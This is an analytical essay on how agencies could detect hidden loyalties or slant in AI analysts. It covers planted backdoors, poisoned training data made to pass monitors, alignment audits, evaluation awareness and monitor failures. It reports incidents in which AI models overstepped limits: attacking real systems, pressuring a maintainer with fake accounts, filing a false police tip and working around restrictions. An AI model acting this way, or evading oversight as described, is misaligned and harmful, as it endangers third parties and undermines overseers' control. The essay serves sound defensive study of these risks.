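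The government's more recent published evaluations are less helpful on this question. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities and cost in April 2026, and its July report on GLM-5.2 has no section on political narratives. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about hacking.

The best current evidence comes from *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), in which the commercial evaluator Vals AI put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. One Chinese model, asked whether China violates human rights, answered yes and listed the evidence. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, and they more often showed bias by agreeing with official positions. They leaned further toward Beijing in Chinese than in English, and generally less when told that a US company was using them, which looks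 more like adjustment to the audience than fixed loyalty. In routine work, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, also used terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

Whether any of this is disloyal depends on whom the model is supposed to serve. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A DeepSeek model that will not discuss a banned subject is following its developer's known legal obligations, so an American agency that buys it anyway can't complain of betrayal. The charge of disloyalty is stronger when the user has no reason to expect the slant. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, an Estonian report found that DeepSeek, when asked about the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue."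 A reader could easily spot that addition, but might not notice if a model left the killings out of a summary of the war.

On this evidence, the Chinese models are slanted, partly because public law requires it and probably partly because of their training data. That is enough reason not to use them for analysis of China. The slant is not evidence of a hidden loyalty, but these results do not rule one out, because ordinary questions would miss a loyalty that appears only in response to a trigger.

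American models have national leanings too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares models by region and language and finds that where a model was made affects its answers. An American agency is less likely to notice a slant it shares, and if it called only foreign slants disloyal, its definition of disloyalty would become a test of nationality.

### A model whose developer forbids some military uses

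Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, then wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labeled the company a supply chain risk.

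Because the Pentagon relied on two legal grounds, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. The court delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. No later decision appears to have changed this by early December.

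Anthropic's restrictions were not disloyalty in the sense used here, because the company stated them openly and the Pentagon openly objected. An analyst who tells her supervisor that she will not work on targeting may be in the wrong job, but she has deceived no one. The appeals court was concerned about what Anthropic might do, not something it had done. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. If a developer did this secretly, so that its model appeared to be trying while giving worse answers on military questions, the model would fit the definition well, with the developer as the favored party.

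The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about whom Claude should obey when its developer and its customer want different things. The Pentagon's best argument is that an army cannot depend on a tool whose maker can change it in the middle of a war. This concern is about reliability, and it would apply even if the maker were completely honest. Anthropic can reply that selling a product does not oblige a company to support every lawful use of it. Neither argument settles what the model itself owes, or to whom.

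A workable rule is that an AI analyst owes loyalty to the party it has been offered to, on terms that both sides know. Those terms can include openly agreed limits, but anyone who adds a secret limit breaches them. Within an agency, the rule means that if a DIA analyst asks the model to leave out reports that contradict her paper, it should not quietly help her, because the agency is the customer. The rule works less well when someone downloads a free model, since nobody has promised the user much.

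### How far the comparison with Montes goes

The comparison is closest on the point that matters most for analytic review, that good work reveals little about loyalty. This is as true of everyday answers from Lamerton and Roger's models as it was of Montes's papers. An agency that buys an already disloyal model also has no loyal period to compare it with, just as the DIA had none for Montes.

Most of the evidence that exposed Montes would not exist for a disloyal AI analyst. The model does not need a handler whose messages the NSA might read, because whoever installed the loyalty can leave it to act alone for years. It also has no private life, so there is no old friend to interview and no student loan for a foreign government to pay off. If a person did install the loyalty, investigators can still look for that person and for traces in the training records, but there is no culprit to find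 if the model's bias arose by accident.

The likely damage is different too. Montes certainly passed on secrets, but an AI analyst on a closed classified network would have trouble sending secrets out unless it could act through connected systems, as the hijacked agents did in CAISI's tests. But it could still slant every summary it wrote, so slanted analysis would probably be a greater danger than theft.

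Montes was one analyst, but an agency can run thousands of identical copies of one model. If analysts at the CIA, the DIA and the State Department all rely on that model to summarize the reporting, they may agree when they coordinate an assessment because they have all read the same slanted summary. Even a well-informed colleague will not ask about a missing report if her own summary also left it out.

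Copies also give testers an advantage that the DIA never had. A model can produce in an afternoon the 528 judgments needed to detect a modest slant in the earlier example. But even a large number of tests can miss a hidden trigger. If one realistic question in 10,000 contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of the 528 questions contains it is only about 5%.

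## Checking an AI model's loyalties before it is used

A few hundred questions will probably miss a rare trigger, so an agency choosing an AI analyst needs other checks. It can find out who made the model and what text the developer trained it on. It can test whether the model's answers change when a different party stands to gain, and examine what happens inside the model as it works. It can also ask the model about its loyalties, though its answer is weak evidence.

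### Where the model came from

The easiest thing to check is a model's supplier, and American law already requires some of this checking. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. It orders the Defense Department to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer. The act also bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the department, though the Defense Secretary can grant waivers, for example for research and testing. The DIA is part of the department, so the ban covers its analysts.

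Other rules are broader. Since the end of June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign contracts with firms on its list of Chinese military companies. A year later, it also may not buy their goods through third parties, except for components. An older statute, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, does not list specific companies. It lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, including intelligence systems, to reduce the risk that an adversary will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. A hidden loyalty in an AI model would be an unwanted function of this kind. The Pentagon used this statute, and a similar one that also covers other agencies, when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

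The exception for components could matter a great deal for AI. A company in Virginia can download an open Chinese model, train it further and sell the result under its own name. Lawyers may disagree about whether the Chinese model counts as a component. A careful buyer will ask where the seller is incorporated, but also which base model the product uses and which models generated its training text.

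An origin rule would keep out most models with the pro-Beijing slant that evaluators have measured, which is a good reason to have one. But officials applying it check ownership and paperwork, not how the model behaves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in Llama 3.3, an American model made by Meta, which no rule about Chinese suppliers would have kept out. A ban on Alibaba would have kept out the disloyal models that Lamerton and Roger built from the company's Qwen models, but only by coincidence, because the researchers had added the loyalty themselves.

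### Screening the training data

Developers can also check a model's training text before the model learns from it. The text is far too long for people to read, so they have another model score each document for signs of trouble. Lamerton and Roger tested this on data they had poisoned themselves, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for concern on a scale from 1 to 5. In a dataset where one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven conversations received a 5, and five of those seven were poisoned. In a dataset where one in 32 was poisoned, three received a 5, and one of those three was poisoned.

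A sample of 100 from the first dataset would contain 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, so the screen gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. That is still useful, because a developer who confirmed even one would know to search the rest.

Real poisoned documents could be much rarer and less obvious than conversations that urge people toward political violence. When Souly and colleagues trained a model to write gibberish, they mixed 250 poisoned documents with roughly 155 million others. A random sample of 100 documents would include a poisoned one about once in 6,200 tries, so the developer has to screen everything. If the screen caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, someone would have to read about 15,750 documents to find the 250. A large company could do that. It could also discard all 15,750, whereas an agency could hardly dismiss every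 employee who fails a polygraph.

A harder problem is that harmful training data may not look harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce training examples that would make a small research model misaligned (inclined to act against its developer's intentions) and also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. The researchers let Claude practice against the monitor, and with enough attempts it produced data that met both requirements.

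The researchers deliberately made the experiment easier for the attacker. An outsider would normally have to guess how the monitor works, though a dishonest employee of the developer might not. The experiment also produced general misalignment, and data that teaches loyalty to a particular government might be easier to notice. Anthropic can use the successful examples to improve its monitors, and screening is only one of its defenses. Even so, the experiment is a reason to have less confidence in a clean screening result.

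A monitor that scores each document separately will also miss an effect that depends on the mixture of documents. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, poisoned lists of numbers had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

Most agencies could not run the screen themselves, because commercial developers rarely publish their training data. An agency could demand access in the contract. Otherwise it has to trust what the developer says it screened and found.

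### Changing only who benefits

Testers can compare a model's answers without seeing any training data. For example, they could write a file of invented reports about troop movements, fuel purchases and a general's speech, and ask how likely an attack is. They would give one copy of the model a version about Cuba and a second copy an otherwise identical version about Guatemala. Neither copy would see the other's file. If the model rates the Cuban attack as less likely in case after case, it is treating the same evidence differently depending on the country.

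Nobody could have done this with Montes. She would have remembered the first file when she read the second, and as a Cuba specialist she would have wondered why she was being asked about an identical crisis in Guatemala. The DIA saw only her judgments of real events, each of which happened once and in one country.

Paired questions also get more out of each case than counting errors does, because both answers in a pair are about an equally hard problem. Suppose testers run 200 pairs and the two answers match in 158 of them. In 30 pairs the model rates the threat lower when the country is Cuba, and in 12 it rates the threat lower when the country is Guatemala. If the name made no difference, those 42 mismatched pairs should split about evenly. Writing $b$ for the 30 and $c$ for the 12, the testers calculate

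$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{18}{\sqrt{42}}\approx 2.8$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The testers also don't need to find out whether an attack took place, which is the hardest part of checking a human analyst's record.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. All seven models showed some country bias in their advice. They often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

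This pattern does not look like loyalty. The seven models came from American, French and Chinese companies, so loyalty to a developer's home government can't explain a pattern they share. It is also hard to say who would gain, since a model that recommends that Washington escalate might please American hawks or an adversary that wants Washington to overreach. More probably, the pattern serves nobody and the models learned it from what people usually write about these countries.

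The study also illustrates a difficulty with swapping names. Britain and Russia have different allies, forces and histories, so a loyal analyst might properly advise them differently. Testers could use invented countries, but these might not bring out a loyalty to a real one. A better approach is to run the same pairs on several models and look for a gap that only the suspect model shows.

Testers get a clearer result if they keep the facts the same and change only who stands to gain. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes one such test. When users asked for the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst, Claude gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, its developer, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Flattery would not explain the difference, since a flattering model would reassure every investor. Claude's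 answers favored its developer without disclosing this to the user, which comes fairly close to disloyalty as defined earlier. But the test covers one narrow kind of question, and nothing suggests that Anthropic intended the result.

Lamerton and Roger used swaps to confirm a loyalty they had planted in a 7-billion-parameter model. They ran the same prompts for the favored politician and for four others. The model behaved loyally in 18% of attempts for the favored politician and in 4% to 8% for each of the others. But the prompts already named the right politician and the right condition. Testers who knew neither would have to try combinations of the two. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations, and the search would still fail if the real beneficiary was not among the 50.

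### How many questions it takes to meet a trigger

A paired test is useless against a triggered loyalty if the trigger never comes up. If a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that at least one of $n$ random inputs contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a trigger in one input in 10,000, testers who try 1,000 random inputs have only a 9.5% chance of meeting it. To have a 95% chance they need

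$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)}\approx 30{,}000$$

A model can easily answer 30,000 questions, but people could not read all the answers carefully. The testers would probably need a second model to grade them, and they would then have to trust that model too.

Even 30,000 inputs may be too few, because a model may not misbehave every time its trigger appears. Lamerton and Roger's models gave the disloyal answer only about 70% of the time, and at that rate testers would need about 43,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The inputs must also resemble the agency's real work. For example, a loyalty might show only when Washington is close to attacking Cuba. Questions drawn from a quiet year would never include that situation, so testing 30,000 of them would be no more likely to reveal the loyalty than testing 1,000.

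Testers can improve their chances by focusing on the cases where a slanted answer would most help a foreign government. If the trigger appears in one of every 100 such cases, testing about 300 of them gives the same 95% chance. This again depends on a good guess about whom the model might serve.

### Audits by people who do not know what to look for

In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for hidden or unwanted aims without knowing what those aims are. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested whether this can work. They trained a model to do whatever it believed its reward models would score highly. Reward models are automatic graders used in training, and they make systematic mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Four teams then tried to find the model's aim without knowing how the researchers had trained the model.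 Three teams could question the model and examine its training data and internals, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the aim.

The result supports giving auditors more access, but only one team failed, so luck or skill could explain the difference. The three successful teams had both kinds of access, so the result also doesn't show which kind helped more. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a later game in which the models hid their abilities, and auditors who could only question the models also failed to identify them.

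Human teams are slow, and a team that already knows the answer can't be reused on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3, each in four versions, for 56 models in total, and then trained the models not to confess. The preference for Russia was one of the 14. Others included flattering users, inventing citations and opposing regulation of AI. The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers repeated it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

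The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect. Across all the tools, the investigator averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

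The investigator achieved these figures under favorable conditions, with ten guesses and working from the premise that there was something to find. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would accuse a model without one. If disloyal models are as rare as disloyal employees, an audit that accuses even a few percent of loyal models will produce mostly false accusations, as the screening polygraph does.

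One of the 14 behaviors resembles a narrow loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation because it rarely claimed to work for Anthropic. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model kept inventing users who worked for Anthropic, so the investigator could see what to test.

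The study's most encouraging result about triggers is that the model's own writing pointed to the condition, so the investigator did not have to wait for it to turn up by chance.

Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique on their models and had much less success. They varied how much the auditor knew. Some auditors knew only that models can have hidden aims, others knew that the aim might be a loyalty, and others also knew the condition that activated it. At these three levels of knowledge, the auditors found nothing in any model with any of five techniques, which included asking direct questions and having the model write the user's turns. When they knew which politician the model favored, direct questions exposed the three main models 10% to 17% of the time. In longer automated audits, 20 for each model at each level of knowledge, the disloyal models were also almost indistinguishable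 from clean ones until the auditor knew nearly everything.

Their tests were small, with 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and knowledge. Even when none of the 30 answers revealed anything, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. They also wrote ten prompts by hand for each technique, while Sheshadri and colleagues had a model generate a wide variety, which may explain much of the difference. But in both studies, hints about the beneficiary made an audit much easier. A counterintelligence service could supply such hints, for example by suggesting that auditors test first for loyalty to Cuba if it is worried about Cuban espionage.

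An audit also covers only the version the auditors examined. A developer can change a model within a week, and the agency would then have to repeat at least part of the audit.

### What inspecting the internals adds

So far the investigators have mostly read what the model wrote. A language model also produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. Researchers with access to them can look for concepts that influence an answer without appearing in it. This is the main reason to inspect a model's internals, since a disloyal model, like a disloyal analyst, might write nothing incriminating.

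One common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any one moment. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Sheshadri and colleagues used this method on a model they had trained to be skeptical of AI regulation. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator identified the behavior in one run of 16. When it could also see the features, it succeeded in eight runs. Several of the features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy.

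But the investigator succeeded in 15 runs when it used tools that only vary the prompts. Over the whole benchmark, the five tools for inspecting or altering a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models and made almost no difference on a second group. On the models that the researchers had trained most effectively not to confess, these tools lowered success by three or four percentage points.

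Inspectors can easily misread a feature or fail to use it. One model in the benchmark cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The features clearly indicated the format of competitive programming problems, yet the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In a model that summarizes cables from Moscow, a feature for Russia will be active constantly, so its activity is not evidence of whom the model serves.

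Researchers can also alter the activations and see what changes. In one test, they added a fixed pattern to the activations to push the models toward honesty. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success fell to 22.3%. Police interrogators have also produced false confessions, and in both cases the remedy is to confirm the confession with other evidence.

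A simpler instrument is the probe. Researchers collect activations from cases where a model is misbehaving and cases where it is not, and then fit a weighted sum that separates them:

$$s=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_kh_k$$

Here the $h$ values are activations, the $w$ values are the weights, and a high score $s$ suggests misbehavior. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which such probes detected planted backdoors. They did not try probes on their own models, and nobody knows whether the method would work against a model trained to deceive its inspectors. The planted behaviors in these experiments may also be easier to detect than real ones, because brief extra training tends to change a small and readable part of a model.

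Few customers can do any of this with a closed commercial model, because the developer does not share the model's internals. An agency that uses an open model can inspect them, but that model may be Chinese.

### Asking the model

In July 2026 an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, showed that a model's own statements may reveal little about its conduct. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software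 project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm.

After UK AISI's July 2026 security incident, researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation and questioned Mythos 5 about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. Models from other companies showed similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

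A loyalty check that relies on asking the model assumes that its answers describe how it will act, and Mythos 5's answers often did not. An agency that asked a model whether it would leave out a report to protect Havana might therefore learn very little from a firm no. The mismatch in Mythos 5 was not disloyalty, since nobody has suggested that it was serving another party.

A model that condemns an attack in one conversation and carries it out in another may simply be producing different text in different circumstances, with no stable intention behind either. When Montes denied something to an investigator, she knew the truth and hid it. The model in that case would not be lying as she did, but its self-report would be no more useful to an investigator than her denials were.

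### When the model suspects a test

Testing a model's behavior avoids the problem with self-report, but the model may recognize the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

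The figure is striking, but it shows only that the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, not that it believed this or changed its behavior. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real work. If the model has the same thought in 90% of ordinary tasks, the thought is almost no evidence of a test. If it has the thought in only 10% of them, the thought multiplies the odds of a test by almost ten, and a model that behaves differently under observation could use it as a fairly good signal.

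*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators reviewed transcripts of automated audits of Mythos 5.2 together with readouts of the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the readouts linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Inspecting internal states is worthwhile here because a model can treat a situation as a test without writing that it does.

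cheema objects that the company reported how often test awareness mattered but not what difference it made. The objection is a good one. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take a risk that it would avoid if it thought the people were real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Anthropic could run the same audits with the internal signs of test awareness suppressed and publish the change in behavior. Without that comparison, a reader of the 43% cannot tell whether the audit results are too favorable or too harsh.

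Montes may have passed her polygraph because she had prepared for it. Similarly, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because of the test, so its good conduct is weak evidence of loyalty.

Testing a model differs from polygraphing an employee in several ways, most of which favor the testers. A person taking a polygraph always knows it is a test, while a model has to infer this from the text it receives. Testers can make that inference harder by using the agency's real questions from last year, with the original reports attached. They can also repeat a test thousands of times with small changes, which they could not do with an employee, and observe what the model does instead of asking about it afterward. However, Montes had to decide to prepare for her polygraph, whereas a model may have learned to recognize tests as an unintended side effect of training. In that case,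 investigators would find no equivalent of her trip to Cuba.

Bad behavior is not excused because a model suspects it is being tested, either. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated in its reasoning, but the maintainer it was pressuring was a real person.

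## Watching an AI analyst at work

Once an agency puts an AI analyst to work, it no longer has to guess which questions to test the model on, because the model is answering real ones. The agency can also monitor the model much more closely than an insider-threat program monitors a person, by keeping every prompt, every document the model opened and every sentence it wrote. Even this complete record may not show whose interests the model is serving.

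### What the records can reveal

The simplest control is to limit what the model can reach, though this does more to prevent theft than to show whether the model is loyal. An AI analyst working on Cuba might be given reporting on Cuba but not Colombia, and no way to send messages outside the building. If it tries to open a file on Colombia, the system blocks and records the attempt. Security staff should look into the attempt, but the model may only have been doing its assigned task too thoroughly.

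Activity logs have a similar weakness. Suppose the model reads 300 reports on the Cuban air force and leaves the three that describe night flights out of its summary. The log will show that it opened all 300, stayed within its permissions and wrote one page. A loyal model would leave the same log. Montes's activity also looked normal, because she looked up only what her job entitled her to read.

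The log is still worth keeping because investigators can replay it. If the agency has stored the prompt, the documents and the exact version of the model, they can run the task again with Guatemala in place of Cuba. They can also have a different model summarize the same reports and see what the first one omitted. But the developer may have retired that version by the time anyone becomes suspicious, so the agency's contract should guarantee it a copy.

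An agency can also require a person to approve what the model does. This works well for visible actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, but badly for summaries. An analyst who has not read the 300 reports behind a summary can judge only whether it makes sense, and if she reads them all, the model saves her little work. A reasonable compromise is to have people redo a random sample of summaries from the original reports. If one summary in 100 is slanted, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. Whoever redoes a slanted summary must still recognize that the omission was not just a mistake.

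Incident reports can help reveal a pattern in what an analyst leaves out. A colleague who finds one report missing will probably blame an ordinary error, but an office that receives 40 such complaints may notice that 35 of the omissions made Cuba look less dangerous. The office can see this only if the complaints record who stood to gain, as well as the fault and the harm.

### What US rules require

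The Biden White House issued the most detailed rules, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, in October 2024. As first published, it forbids agencies to circulate analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers. For uses it classes as high-impact, agencies must assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies, including the memorandum behind this framework.

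Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, comes closer to addressing slant. It directs agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user." Like the definition of disloyalty used here, this rule depends partly on what the user can see. But the order is mainly about diversity policies and allows exceptions for national security systems. It also covers only what developers do on purpose, so it would not apply to a slant toward Beijing that a model acquired by accident from the web.

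Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the agencies' standards for analysis, requires finished intelligence to be objective regardless of what software the analyst used. ODNI's ethics principles for AI, published in 2020, call for systems that are lawful, transparent, objective, secure and subject to human judgment. An agency could cite the word "objective" to justify testing AI systems for slant, but the principles do not require it.

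Congress has concentrated on security. Besides banning DeepSeek, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI that covers tampering, poisoned training data and insider threats. It also creates a team to develop a common way to assess models. Congress attached that year's intelligence authorization act, which requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign states. Congress passes these acts annually, so the requirements can change quickly.

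None of the provisions described here requires an agency to test whom a model favors. They cover accuracy, security, legality and, in the 2025 order, ideology. Security staff who look for tampering might well find a planted loyalty, but they would have no reason to look for an accidental one. An agency could comply with all of these provisions while using a model that is accurate on most questions and hard to hack but slightly biased toward the Cuban government.

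### A false tip to the police

American intelligence agencies have published little about how well they monitor their own AI analysts, so the best evidence comes from developers. Anthropic has disclosed several cases in which its models did things the company had not intended. OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in September 2026, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

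On 18 July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out forms.

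The police first heard about the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the company's two-month delay "unacceptable," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases. Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It attributed most of the behavior to "persistence,"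 meaning that when Claude can't finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training, and it has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

Anthropic's explanation is believable, and it makes these cases poor examples of disloyalty. The models pushed too hard to complete their assigned tasks, and no outside party gained anything. Montes, by contrast, stayed within her permissions while serving someone else. A monitor that looks for broken rules might catch the model that sent the tip but miss one that behaved like her.

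The delay is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to find disloyalty by monitoring. The false tip was crude and made on a public website, and the company that owned the model was keeping records of its behavior. A slightly slanted summary would be much harder to notice.

### The search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had already found more serious incidents, in which its models broke into real computer systems during four cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

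Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of the affected organizations had not detected the activity themselves. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates risks from AI models, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January.

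The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. One person reading the flagged transcripts at one a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would have needed about 77 years, so it is hard to avoid using a model to monitor models.

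However, a monitor can be misled. Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated. A DIA investigator likewise accepted Montes's answers in 1996. Anthropic also already knew what the monitors had to catch, so the good results deserve some caution.

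Resampling was the most useful technique for questions of loyalty. Researchers restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

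An agency could test a suspicious summary by changing who benefits and resampling. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence in these four cases, so the models look reckless rather than disloyal.

Anthropic also admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, and it has added tests for such misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier, an automatic filter that flags suspicious actions by a model. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

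Filters can also fail unnoticed. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which affected the company's rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report. METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

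The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

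METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was checking it. Because Anthropic had that power, METR's criticism is more credible than praise would have been.

METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, the model's limited ability, offers little comfort to an intelligence agency. A model may need great skill to cause a catastrophe without being caught, but it needs very little to leave three reports out of a summary. Lamerton and Roger planted a political loyalty in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The argument will also weaken for catastrophic risks as models improve.

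In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) listed "Decision Sabotage within Major Governments" among the ways a model might cause serious harm. However, it set aside threats in which people's deliberate wrongdoing plays a central part, which would exclude most planted loyalties. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic does address these, and argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

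On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). According to the headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

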